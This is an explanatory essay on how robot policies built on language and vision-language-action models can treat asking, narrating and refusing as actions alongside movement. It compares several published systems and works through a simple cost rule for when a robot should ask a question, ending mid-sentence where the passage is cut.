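# Speaking to humans as one action among motor actions in robot policies

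## What it means for a robot to treat speech as an action

A robot policy is a function that maps a robot's observations and instructions to its next action. The output is usually a motor action, which is a command that moves the robot, such as a target for a joint or the gripper. Since about 2022, roboticists have also built policies on large language models and vision-language models (networks that take in images and text and produce text), and these policies can output words too. The robot can ask a person a question, report on its progress or turn down a request. Anything it says or shows in words to a person is an utterance. Treating speech as an action means letting the policy choose utterances the way it chooses movements, so that asking "which one?" is one of the robot's options, alongside reaching left and reaching right.

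*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person telling a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave. Two bowls stand on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The person has not said which one they mean, and heating the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot can reach for the metal bowl, reach for the plastic bowl, or ask. Arguably the robot need not ask here, since metal does not belong in a microwave. The choice would be harder if both bowls were plastic and one held somebody's breakfast. The ask decision is the choice between consulting a person and continuing alone.

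### What the robot can and cannot observe

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a language-following policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

that is, the probability of each possible output $A_t$ at time $t$, given the observation $o_t$. The observation has three parts: camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$, and the robot's sense of its own body $q_t$, such as its joint angles. In the kitchen, $I_t$ shows the counter with both bowls and $\ell_t$ is the sentence about the microwave.

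That list doesn't include which bowl the person wants. Ren and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step while seeing only part of its world. In their version, each scenario consists of an environment, an instruction and a goal, and the instruction reveals only part of the goal. Better cameras would not reveal the rest, because only the person knows it.

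A robot can ask a person for a fact it is missing. Unlike moving a bowl, asking about the bowls leaves the counter unchanged, but the reply becomes part of the next observation, and the policy can use it to choose what to do next. Mathematically, speaking and moving belong to the same class, because each is an output that takes time and leads to a new observation. Whether a real robot can choose between them depends on how its builders have connected words to movements.

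### Two places where words can enter

Many robots split the work between two models. A planner is a language model that chooses the next step in words and leaves the movement to a separate controller. What it chooses from is often a library of skills, short trained behaviours such as picking up a can, each of which the planner can call by name. The planner in Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, worked this way and could also put questions to a person. Kadam and Parsa factor the policy into two, which amounts to choosing in two stages (the sign $\sim$ means "is drawn from"):

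$$z_t \sim \pi_{\text{upper}}(\,\cdot \mid \text{instruction, images so far}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{lower}}(\,\cdot \mid z_t, \text{current images, body state})$$

The upper policy reads the instruction and the images so far and produces an intermediate step $z_t$, such as "pick up the plastic bowl". The lower policy turns $z_t$ into motor actions and, in this form, never receives the original instruction. Speech is easy to add to the upper policy, which already writes text and could also write "ask which bowl".

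The other place to add speech is the network that produces the motor actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model that developers have trained further on robot data so that it outputs motor actions. The same network could output both words and movements, with no planner in between.

Commercial systems combine the two levels. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a Google planner that converses with people, processes a continuous video feed and controls the robot's movements through a VLA that a developer has registered as a tool. Kadam and Parsa describe a newer arrangement without a VLA, in which Google's general models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced for robotics in October and November 2026, plan the task and then write and run the control code themselves. Google has published no details of the method.

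### How a movement becomes a token

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, whereas motor actions are continuous quantities. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term VLA, divided each dimension of movement into 256 equal bins and assigned every bin a token. Each motor action had eight parts: the gripper's displacement along three axes, its rotation about three axes, how far it opens, and a signal that the task is over. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and replies with a short string of integers.

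If the gripper's sideways movement in one step ranges from −5 cm to +5 cm in the training data (these figures are invented), each of the 256 bins is about 0.39 mm wide. To line up with the plastic bowl, the gripper must shift by +2 cm, which is 7 cm above the bottom of the range. Since 7/10 × 256 = 179.2, the shift falls in bin 179, counting from zero. The model outputs the token for 179, and software converts it back to the centre of the bin, 2.01 cm. Within the range, the rounding error is at most half a bin, or about 0.2 mm. The other continuous dimensions work the same way. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open-source successor, divides only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into bins, so that a few extreme movements don't widen every bin.

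RT-2 takes its movement tokens from the existing vocabularies of its two vision-language models. One model already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so the same token stands for the number 179 and for movement bin 179. For the other, Brohan and colleagues overwrote the 256 least frequent tokens with movements, and *OpenVLA* does the same. Tokens that once stood for bits of English now stand for movements, which *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) likens, in a borrowed phrase, to "controlling your arm by verbally saying which muscles should contract". The overwritten tokens have no natural order, but the bins do, since bin 179 is next to bin 180. *MolmoAct* (2025) therefore gives neighbouring bins neighbouring tokens, so that the model does not have to learn the order from scratch.

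Speech is most literally one action among others when a robot policy represents movements as symbols, called action tokens, in the same vocabulary as words. The network then computes a probability for each token, including the one that begins "Which bowl?" and the one for a 2 cm shift.

Binning is also slow because it needs one token per dimension per step, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *OAT*, and the tokens are written one after another. Current policies mostly predict an action chunk, a short run of future motor actions produced together, because chunks reduce the build-up of small errors. With binning, a chunk of 50 steps in seven dimensions would take 350 tokens. Even without chunks, RT-2's largest version, with 55 billion parameters, managed between one and three motor actions a second.

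### Action experts

The usual remedy today is an action expert, a part of the VLA that generates continuous movements and is separate from the part that generates text. Kadam and Parsa call the flow-matching type, described below, the current default in frontier systems. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds an expert of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of 3 billion. Both belong to one transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and the expert can use what the larger part has computed from the images and the instruction. The expert outputs motor actions in chunks of 50 and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. At that rate, one chunk covers a second of movement.

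Flow matching starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a usable chunk. In training, the developers take a recorded chunk $A$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape and blend the two:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

with $\tau$ between 0 (all noise) and 1 (the recording). The expert learns to predict the direction from noise to recording, $A - \epsilon$, given the blend and the observation. On the robot there is no recording, so the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions. Suppose the noise for one joint is 0.9 and a good movement would put it at 0.3. The direction is −0.6, and ten steps of one tenth each, the number that Black and colleagues use, bring the value down by 0.06 at a time until it reaches 0.3. This happens for every joint and every step of the chunk at once, with no rounding into bins.

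If the recordings include reaches to both bowls, a model that averaged the reaches would send the gripper into the gap between the bowls. A flow-matching expert avoids this because it can represent both reaches and sample one. But the starting noise may then determine which bowl goes into the microwave, and the resulting chunk looks as decisive as any other. The expert produces only joint and gripper values, so it cannot output a question. Any words have to come from the text-generating part of the network or from a planner above it.

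### Four kinds of utterance, and text that is not one

A robot asks a clarification question when it needs information to choose well, such as "The metal bowl or the plastic one?" It usually delays its movement until the person replies. In narration, the robot says what it is doing or is about to do, such as "I am picking up the plastic bowl", and it can speak while moving. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) describes a model built for narration, which outputs a statement for the person together with its action tokens. An answer responds to a question from the person, such as "Is the microwave empty?" Vision-language models learn to answer from their original training on questions about images, and Brohan and colleagues kept such data in the training mix so that RT-2 would keep its general knowledge.

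In a refusal, the robot tells the person that it will not do what they asked, as in "I won't heat the metal bowl." Refusal overlaps with abstention, which is declining to act or answer when a request is unclear, impossible or unsafe, but a robot can abstain in silence. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain. A good result on refusing tool calls does not by itself show that the robot tells the person why it didn't heat the bowl.

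Many VLAs also write text that isn't addressed to anyone. Kadam and Parsa describe models that reason in words before they act, setting out plans, subtasks, and the positions of objects and the gripper. In one such system, the added reasoning raised the success rate by 28 percentage points without any new robot data. The text feeds back into the model and shapes the motor actions that follow. A developer can read it on a screen, and it may look just like narration ("the plastic bowl is on the left; move left"). It isn't an utterance, though, because it is meant to improve the next movement rather than to address a person, and training may never have rewarded it for informing a reader.

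### When speech is an ordinary action

Speech would be an ordinary action in the full sense if three conditions held. The same model would produce both words and movements. The same training signal would teach the robot both to reach well and to ask well. And the robot would be able to choose either at the same moment, so that when it could reach for a bowl, it could ask a question instead.

RT-2 fully meets the first condition, since words and movements share all its weights. It largely meets the second, because both kinds of output are tokens that the model learns to predict in one training run. It fails the third because Brohan and colleagues restrict its output to valid action tokens when the prompt is a robot task. They do this because a robot arm cannot execute an English sentence. Although RT-2 can discuss a photograph of two bowls, it cannot ask which bowl is meant when told to put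 one in the microwave.

Newer VLAs differ most in their training signal. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) connects a text tower and an action-expert tower through shared attention, and its training objective adds a weighted text term to the movement term. If that weight is zero, the model is trained only on movement. *ScaleVLA* (2026) separates language and movement further by training only the action head and leaving the underlying vision-language model unchanged. Even a model trained on both terms learns only what the data contain. Most robot data come from people steering the robot by remote control, who already know, for example, which bowl they want, so the recordings are unlikely to include a pause to ask.

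With planners, the pattern is roughly the reverse. The planner of Huang and colleagues can ask a question instead of naming a skill, so it selects between speaking and acting. But the skills are separately trained policies, and the planner has no robot training, only worked examples in its prompt. In the system of Ren and colleagues, a planner proposes next steps, a separate statistical rule filters them, and the robot asks a question unless exactly one option remains.

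A robot that executes a chunk of actions before consulting its model again cannot decide to ask a question in between. On one simulated benchmark, *ScaleVLA* predicts 16 steps and carries out eight before it replans. A planner that waits for each skill to finish has longer gaps, though Hansen and Xu say that theirs keeps reasoning while the robot moves. The narrating model in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* raises a different difficulty because it produces its statement and its action tokens together, so the robot never has to choose between talking and moving.

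### Oversight and three views of the design

Besides helping a robot finish its task, speech helps a person keep control of it. Oversight is a person's ability to know what the robot is doing, to correct it and to stop it. Narration and answers help the person know what the robot is doing, provided they are true. By asking a clarifying question, the robot gives the person a chance to correct it before anything has gone wrong. Stopping depends least on the robot's words, because the person needs a command or a switch that works whatever the robot is saying. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises a model that can explain its approach while acting and that users can redirect in plain language. If that claim holds up outside the company's own account, the model would help people know what the robot is doing and correct it.

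Researchers disagree about which design best serves these goals. Some think a single model should choose between speech and movement, because both depend on the same interpretation of the scene and of what the person wants. Others would use a calibrated rule outside the model to decide whether to ask the person a question, because language models can give wrong answers with high confidence. A third group wants separate components for speech and movement, because movement needs a speed and precision that text generation lacks, and because training a network to control movement can make it worse at language.

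## The case for one model that chooses between speaking and moving

People who want one model to choose between speaking and moving argue that both decisions draw on the same knowledge. A robot told to "put the bowl in the microwave" needs to know how many bowls are on the counter, what they are made of and how far it has got with the task, both to decide whether to ask a question and to move well. A separate component that decided when to speak would have to interpret the scene again or work from a summary, which might omit relevant details such as a second bowl.

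Lin, Nai and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of this argument in *OneTwoVLA*. They object to pairing a slow model that reasons with a fast model that moves, because neither has information about what the other can do. In one of their tests, a separate planner instructed the robot to add green onion to a dish when there was none. They also object to the delay. When an oil bottle slipped from the gripper, the planner flagged the problem only after the robot had moved into position to pour, when it was hard to recover. Lin and colleagues are writing about reasoning in general, but asking a person is one of their cases, and both objections apply to it. A planner without information about which objects the gripper tends to drop has no basis for deciding when to ask for help with them, and asking which bottle to use is of little use once the robot has started pouring.

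*Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* applies similar reasoning to narration. It argues that developers should train a robot from the start to describe its behaviour as well as to move, instead of adding descriptions to a finished policy.

Kadam and Parsa partly agree with this. They advise developers to start with a single model, but to choose a hierarchy if users need to correct the robot while it works. One of their examples of a hierarchy is the two-level system that Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hi Robot*.

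"One model" covers a range of designs. In Inner Monologue and Hi Robot, a planner can speak and direct movement, but other networks carry out the movement. OneTwoVLA and the joint action-language model produce both words and movements in a single network.

### Inner Monologue: asking as the planner's next line

Huang and colleagues built the kitchen version of Inner Monologue on SayCan, an earlier system in which a language model scores how well each skill fits the instruction. A second score, learned from robot experience, estimates whether the skill would work from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two scores and picks the skill with the highest product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model gives "pick up the plastic bowl" 0.5 and "open the microwave" 0.3, but the bowl is out of reach, so the second scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.27,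 so the robot opens the microwave.

SayCan's language model receives no feedback on whether a step succeeded, so if the robot drops the bowl, the planner continues as though the bowl were still in the gripper. Inner Monologue fixes this by adding feedback to the planner's prompt. After a failed grasp, the system adds a note that the step did not succeed, and the planner, which works by continuing the text, can propose the same grasp again. Other notes list the objects in view. In the kitchen tasks, the planner was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters.

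The system was tested in 120 evaluations in an office kitchen, and in some of them a person deliberately made skills fail. SayCan alone completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding notes on whether each skill had succeeded raised the figure to 48.7%, and adding notes on visible objects as well raised it to 60.4%. The difference was largest when people interfered. On tasks that combined driving around the kitchen with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded under interference, while the version with both kinds of notes succeeded 75% of the time.

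These figures measure the effect of feedback. They are not evidence that robots do better when they can talk to people, because the planner did not ask questions in the systems that Huang and colleagues compared. People did contribute to the best result, but only by telling the planner which objects the robot's camera could see. Huang and colleagues used people for this to make the object notes as accurate as possible. When they tried two automatic recognisers on ten kitchen episodes, the one with the better overall accuracy still missed 28% of the objects. A separate experiment with a tabletop arm used automatic feedback throughout, and there the success rate rose from 20% to 90% over ten runs of each of two tasks. So the benefit of feedback doesn't depend on a person providing it, but that experiment did not involve questions either.

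The planner asked questions only in a case study. After planning each step, it wrote either "and continue" and went on to plan the next skill, or "and ask" and composed a question. The person's answer then went into the prompt for the next step. With the two bowls, the planner might send the robot to the counter, add "and ask", and then write "Which bowl do you want?"

This is about the simplest way to make speech an action. The same model that receives the instruction and the history of the task also decides whether to ask, by predicting which phrase comes next. But the planner doesn't weigh the disruption of interrupting someone against the harm of a mistake, and no one has trained it on when questions help. It has only the worked examples in its prompt as a guide.

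The prompt for the case study contains 11 sample tasks, and the robot asks a total of eight questions in six of them. Four are about what is on a counter or table or in a drawer. Two are about whether the robot has managed to do something, such as pick up a thin chocolate bar. Only two ask what the person wants. The other six questions ask for information that the planner can't see for itself, since PaLM reads only text, and a current planner that takes in images could probably answer most of them without asking. The case study is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem about the kitchen problem with the bowls, where only the person knows the missing fact. Huang and colleagues also present the questions as examples, without counting how often the planner asked when it should have or asked unnecessarily.

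Huang and colleagues observed that the planner ended a task when a person told the robot "please stop", which matters for oversight. It responded with "done", the word that ends a task, although nothing in the prompt had told it to do so on that request. They present this as one of several abilities that emerged without similar examples, and add that these abilities vary in consistency.

This is a nice result, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop when asked. The words "please stop" went into the prompt like any other text, and the robot stopped because the planner predicted "done", when it could have predicted another skill. In some other cases, Huang and colleagues found that planners' output did not reflect the feedback in their prompts and included skills for objects that weren't there. In the sample tasks, the person's remarks also come between skills, so even a correct prediction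 might not halt a movement that has already begun.

### Hi Robot: an utterance inside a command

Shi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Physical Intelligence, replaced both the planner and the library of separate skills. Their planner is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, so it can process images of the counter directly. It directs a single VLA, the π0 model of Black and colleagues. Both networks start from the same pretrained vision-language model and differ mainly in that the VLA has an action expert.

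The upper network, or high-level policy, reads the images and the person's request and writes a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". It can also include an utterance in the command. With $u_t$ for the utterance, which may be empty, and $c_t$ for the rest of the command, the system works like this:

$$(u_t, c_t) \sim \pi_{\text{upper}}(\,\cdot \mid I_t, \ell_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{lower}}(\,\cdot \mid I_t, c_t, q_t)$$

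As before, $I_t$ stands for the images, $\ell_t$ for the person's words, $q_t$ for the robot's body state and $A_t$ for the motor actions. Software cuts $u_t$ out of the command and sends it to a speech synthesiser, which plays it to the person. The lower network receives only $c_t$. (The upper network writes the verbal responses, as the paper's description of the method makes clear, although a figure caption attributes them to the lower one.) If someone with lactose intolerance asks for a sandwich, the lower network can work on the bread while the robot tells them that it will leave out the cheese.

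The system reruns the upper network every second, or sooner if the person speaks. This improves on a planner that runs only between skills, because the robot has a chance to speak every second and the upper network issues a new command as soon as a person says "that's not trash." The robot can also work out what "that" refers to, because the upper network receives the images along with the words.

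In this design, though, speech accompanies a movement command rather than replacing it. If the upper network writes "Which bowl?" together with "pick up the metal bowl", the speaker plays the question while the arm reaches for the metal bowl. To make the robot wait, the upper network would have to decide separately to write a command that keeps the arm still. The robot can keep moving during a confirmation like the one about the cheese, but it needs to wait for the answer to a clarification question.

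The training data have the same weakness. Robot recordings contain hardly any conversation, so Shi and colleagues generated it from the recorded movements. They cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one, for example "pick up the lettuce". They then gave a large vision-language model the images, the label and the labels of the earlier steps, and prompted it to generate what a person might have said to prompt the skill and how the robot might have replied. For the lettuce, the person might have asked the robot to add some. For variety, they specified types of situation, such as a user who says what not to do or who corrects an earlier request, and types of reply, including confirmations, clarifications and responses to errors. The upper network learned to predict the labels and replies from the images and the generated requests.

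Inventing dialogue for existing recordings is a clever way to get a lot of it with little effort, and it helped. Without the synthetic data, the upper network ignored remarks such as "this is not trash", and the robot put pickles in sandwiches for people who had ruled them out. But the invented dialogue adds no pauses to the recordings, so each reply is paired with the skill that the robot's operator performed next. If the reply is a question, the network seems to learn to ask it and carry on without an answer. It can learn from such examples how to phrase a clarifying question and what kind of request tends to prompt one, but it is harder to see how it would learn to wait for the answer.

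Shi and colleagues evaluated the robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running measured the share of the upper network's commands that fitted the request and the scene, and the share of objects that ended up in the right place. On the first measure, Hi Robot beat a version that used GPT-4o as the planner by more than 40% on average. GPT-4o is a much larger model, but Shi and colleagues had not trained it on their data. It often lost track of the situation once the robot started handling things, and one of its commands was to pick up the Bermuda Triangle.

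Neither score covers what the robot said. A robot that did everything correctly without speaking would get full marks, and asking a good question would raise its score only if the answer led to a better command. The results are good evidence that a trained planner follows complicated requests and corrections, but they don't show whether it speaks at the right times.

One comparison seems to favor two models over one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having two. Shi and colleagues also trained π0 directly on the synthetic requests, with no upper network. This flat version often went back to clearing everything off the table when the person had asked for only some of it. They conclude that separating high-level reasoning from low-level control helps. But the flat version also had no step in which it put its next move into words, and the benefit may have come from that step rather than from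 the second network. Shi and colleagues themselves say that the split into two models isn't fundamental, and that combining them would be a natural next step.

### OneTwoVLA: a token for writing and a token for moving

Lin and colleagues built a model much like that. They started from π0, kept its action expert, and trained the network to decide at each step whether to write or to move. To decide, it reads the current images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$, the last text that it wrote, $R$, and the images from the moment when it wrote that text, $I_{\text{ref}}$. It then outputs one of two special tokens, one for reasoning and one for acting:

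$$d_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid I_t, I_{\text{ref}}, \ell_t, R), \qquad d_t \in \{\text{reason}, \text{act}\}$$

If it picks "reason", it writes a new text to replace $R$. The text normally describes the scene, sets out a plan, sums up what the robot has done and names the next step. If the model picks "act", the action expert produces a chunk of movement, using the same inputs and the state of the robot's body:

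$$A_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid I_t, I_{\text{ref}}, \ell_t, R, q_t)$$

Suppose a person asks the robot for a cocktail without saying which one. The model should pick "reason" and write a question. When the person answers "Mojito", the system adds the question and answer to the instruction. The old text is then out of date, so the model should pick "reason" again and write a plan that starts with lime and mint. It should then pick "act", and the arm starts to move.

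Of the four designs, this one comes closest to treating speech as one action among others. At any step the network can write instead of moving, and it makes that choice with a single token. But writing is not always speaking, because the model uses the same "reason" token to update its private notes and to ask the person a question. Whether the person hears anything depends on what the model then writes.

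#### How it learns when to write

The model learns from recorded demonstrations which token to pick. Lin and colleagues divide each recording into intervals for reasoning and intervals for acting. The correct token is "reason" only when the model is in a reasoning interval and its text is out of date. Otherwise, it is "act". They used Google's Gemini 2.5 to find the reasoning intervals, which mostly come just after the robot has finished a subtask, and to write much of the text. For a cooking task with eggs and tomatoes, human annotators judged 81.5% of the intervals correct.

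Questions enter the data in much the same way. The developers insert steps such as "ask question" and "receive answer" into the plan for a task. Gemini then places reasoning intervals around those steps, with text containing a question, an answer and a plan that changes after the answer. Unlike the synthetic dialogue for Hi Robot, these examples show the robot getting an answer and acting on it. But the developers still decide in advance where each question goes. The model learns to reproduce that decision, without data on what would have happened if the robot hadn't asked.

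The decision token also poses a practical problem because most of any recording is movement, which makes "act" nearly always the right answer. If 50 frames out of 1,000 fell in reasoning intervals (an invented figure), a model that always picked "act" would be right at least 95% of the time and would never speak. Lin and colleagues found that their model sometimes failed to start reasoning when it should. As an optional remedy, they add training examples in which the text is out of date and the correct token is "reason", which works by making the model more inclined to write in general. Silence from such a robot is also hard to interpret, because the robot may have no need to ask or may have failed to produce the "reason" token.

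#### What the interaction tests show

Lin and colleagues tested interaction on two tasks, with ten interactions each. In the hotpot task, the robot was already cooking beef when the person asked it to add another vegetable, and it had to ask which of three they wanted. In the cocktail task, the robot had to ask which cocktail the person wanted. In three other trials, the person interrupted to ask for lemon vodka instead of orange, and the robot had to put one bottle down and fetch the other. OneTwoVLA handled all 20 interactions. The comparison system, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a separate planner and π0 as the lower network, handled 13, eight in the hotpot task and five in the cocktail task.

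A score of 20 out of 20 is impressive for a robot that also has to pour the drink, but 20 interactions is a small sample. A robot that could handle only 86% of such interactions would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The robot had also seen these kinds of interaction in training. And where the request was ambiguous, a question was the right response, so the score doesn't show how often the robot would ask unnecessarily.

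The comparison with the separate planner is also indirect. Lin and colleagues trained their own model on demonstrations that included questions but used Gemini without further training, so their result could reflect the training more than the unified design. Shi and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their trained planner beat a larger general model despite being separate from the network that moved the arm. A fairer test would train a separate planner and a unified model on the same dialogues. Newer general models might also do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o did.

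The more interesting test used 20 scenarios that were not in the robot data. Lin and colleagues trained a version of the model on 16,000 additional synthetic examples of images with instructions and reasoning, some of which included interaction with a person. It succeeded 72.5% of the time. (Since 72.5% of 20 is 14.5, there must have been more trials than scenarios, but Lin and colleagues do not give the number.) When the person said "cook meat" and there were two plates of meat on the table, the robot asked which plate. This is almost the same problem as the two bowls, and the robot solved it without having seen that interaction in its robot data. The version without the extra examples failed to interpret such requests. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for the single-model view, because the network that controls the arm also used knowledge from pictures and text to decide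 when to speak.

In another experiment, by contrast, Lin and colleagues' robot handled an ambiguous instruction without needing to ask. They put two identical cubes on a table, with two identical bottles behind them, and told the robot to grasp "the cube" or "the bottle". The annotations for this task had the model choose for itself, with text saying, in effect, that there were two cubes and it would take the left one. Over 20 trials, it took the left cube nine times and the right one 11 times. With the bottles, it took the left one eight times and the right one 12 times. Plain π0, without the text, always chose the object on the right.

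Picking one of several identical cubes at random is sensible. But the network that asks about two plates of meat is built the same way as the network that picks a cube, and they behave differently because of what the annotators wrote. A unified design lets a robot use all its information about the scene when it decides whether to ask, but doesn't ensure that it will.

#### What talking costs the robot

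OneTwoVLA's arm may have to wait each time the model writes. On the graphics card that Lin and colleagues used, choosing to act and producing a chunk of actions takes about 0.1 seconds. Writing 20 tokens takes 0.85 seconds, 100 tokens 2.3 seconds and 200 tokens 4.4 seconds. A short question would hardly delay the robot, but a full update of its notes stops it for a few seconds. Over a whole task the delay is small. In one 183-second trial of the egg dish, the robot spent 16 seconds reasoning, in five separate bouts. The delay would matter more if a robot had to narrate continuously, or warn someone while its arm was moving towards them. Lin and colleagues suggest that future systems could write and move at the same time.

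OneTwoVLA's results show no sign that writing text made the robot clumsier. On three long tasks, with 20 trials per task, OneTwoVLA succeeded 87% of the time and π0 57%. In a simpler test of picking up objects, π0's error in predicting recorded movements was 62% higher than OneTwoVLA's. The text seems to have helped the model learn the movements, at least on data its developers had annotated carefully. Other researchers, however, find that training for language and training for control can interfere with each other.

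The model is slightly less unified than its name suggests. The part that generates text and the action expert are in one network and train together, but the first learns by predicting tokens and the second by flow matching. An "act" token only passes control to the action expert, whereas an action token in RT-2 specifies the movement itself.

### Words and movements in one string

The model in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* writes a description of the next step and the action tokens for that step as a single string, without an action expert. It learns both by predicting tokens. The setting is simple. An arm moves a pointer across a board to push blocks, so each motor action is a pair of numbers, one per direction. The recordings come with nearly 400,000 short captions of what the arm is doing, which the model learns to produce as its descriptions.

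Depending on the prompt, the model outputs only action tokens, only a description, or both, so the robot never decides whether to speak. The paper suggests that in practice a robot should give a new description only after it has finished what it last described, and that a special prompt or an external module could enforce this. Either would put the decision about when to speak outside the model, whereas the single-model view calls for the model to make that decision itself.

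The order of the string matters more than it might seem. A language model writes from left to right, and each token can depend on the ones before it. If $w$ is the description and $a$ the action tokens, the two orders are

$$P(w)\,P(a \mid w) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(a)\,P(w \mid a)$$

Both the words and the movement depend on the images and the instruction. The description can also influence the movement, but only if the model generates the words first. If the movement comes first, the description is a report on tokens the model has already chosen. Neither order forces the two to agree. The paper states that a match is not guaranteed, and separate tests are needed to find out whether robots' words do match their movements.

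The paper reports no success rates, so it doesn't show whether adding narration made the robot better at its tasks. Instead, it compares the model's predicted movements with recorded ones. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two movements point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With ten bins per dimension, the average similarity rose from 0.006 without descriptions to 0.145 with them. With 50 bins, it fell slightly, from 0.015 to 0.011. When the model was first trained to answer questions about robot videos, the figure for 50 bins rose from 0.011 to 0.160.

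The paper concludes that movements benefit from narration in many cases, which seems generous given these numbers. The best similarity was 0.16, which means that the predicted direction was only weakly related to the recorded one. The average squared error fell from 0.0023 to 0.0020 in the best case, and the square root of 0.0020 is about 0.045. The model's action tokens range from −0.05 to 0.05, so a typical error was nearly as large as the biggest movement the model could make. A slight improvement in such poor predictions might not carry over to a model that worked well. Lin and colleagues' results are better evidence that text can help with movement, although their text was mostly planning rather than narration.

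The paper also points out a difficulty with using one training signal for words and movements. When a model learns by predicting tokens, every wrong token counts as equally wrong, even though some wrong movements are nearly right. If the correct bins are 20 and 25, for example, 21 and 24 would move the pointer almost correctly, while 5 and 45 would send it far off course. This is a drawback of treating movements as words, which is otherwise the tidiest way to make speech an action.

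### How close the designs come

The table compares the four designs on the three conditions for speech as an ordinary action.

| Design | One model for words and movements? | One training signal for both? | Free to choose either at the same moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue, Huang and colleagues | No. The planner writes and separate skills move the robot. | No. The planner has no robot training. | Only between skills |
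| Hi Robot, Shi and colleagues | No. There are two networks with a common starting point. | No. Each network has its own training. | About once a second, but an utterance comes with a command and does not replace it |
| OneTwoVLA, Lin and colleagues | Largely. It is one network, with an action expert for movement. | Partly. Text and movement have different objectives in one training process. | Yes, between writing and moving |
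| *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* | Yes | Yes | No. The prompt decides. |

No design clearly meets every criterion. The joint action-language model unifies words and movements most completely, but it doesn't let the robot choose when to use them. OneTwoVLA does, but it needs a separate component for movement. That seems the better tradeoff for anyone who wants robots to ask questions, since the person being asked has no reason to care whether the arm's movements were first generated as tokens.

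Training is the harder problem. The argument for one model is that the network with information about the task and the scene is best placed to decide when to speak. In all four systems, though, that decision came largely from the people who wrote the sample questions in a prompt, a large model that invented dialogue, annotators who marked where a question should go, or whoever chose the prompt. Even a single training signal would not be enough if it only rewarded the robot for copying such examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on hand-picked rules about which steps need reasoning, and they suggest reinforcement learning so that a robot could learn from the results of its choices.

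## When asking pays for a robot trained on reward

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. To learn when to ask, the robot needs a reward that reflects both the value of an answer and the burden of interrupting someone.

### Questions as steps in a plan

*Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) treats utterances as steps in a plan, alongside physical actions. Each action has effects, and preconditions that must hold before an agent can perform it. To move from the kitchen to the hall, an agent must be in the kitchen, and afterwards it is in the hall. Utterances also have preconditions and effects, but their effects are on people's beliefs. If a robot asks a person to do something, the precondition is that the person can do it, and the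 effect is that the person believes the robot wants it done.

A planner of this kind works backwards from its goal, picking an action that would achieve it and then looking for other actions that would satisfy the missing preconditions. If the planner lacks a fact it needs, finding out that fact becomes a goal too. Cohen and Perrault define a question as a request that the hearer inform the speaker of something, so a planner that needs to know where Mary is, and believes that Joe knows, can plan to ask Joe. In the same way, a robot that needs to know which bowl a person means before it can pick it up can plan to ask the person.

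Joe might not answer, so Cohen and Perrault put a separate step between hearing a request and wanting to comply with it, although they concede that their version of the step is trivial. A bigger gap for a kitchen robot is that their planner treats each fact as either known or unknown and assigns no penalty to any action. The theory explains how a question can belong in the same plan as a movement, but it doesn't help a robot decide whether to ask when it is fairly sure which bowl the person means and would have to interrupt a phone call to check.

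### What an answer is worth

Suppose both bowls are plastic, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person meaning the one on the left. Heating the wrong bowl loses 10 points and asking a question loses 1. If the robot takes the left bowl without asking, its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it loses only 1, so it should ask. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss from going ahead falls to 0.5, and the robot should stay silent. It should also stay silent at a probability of 0.7 if asking loses 4 points.

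If $p$ is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, $L$ the loss from a mistake and $c$ the cost of a question, asking pays when

$$(1-p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a mistake reduces the reward by 10 and asking reduces it by 1, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If a mistake could start a fire and would reduce the reward by 100, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure.

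This rule assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot understands the answer. Suppose the answer that the robot hears is right only 90% of the time. Acting on it then carries an expected loss of 1, plus 1 for the question, which is still better than 3. At 80%, asking and not asking come out equal. A more general version of the comparison allows for any set of replies $y$ and actions $a$, with reward $R$:

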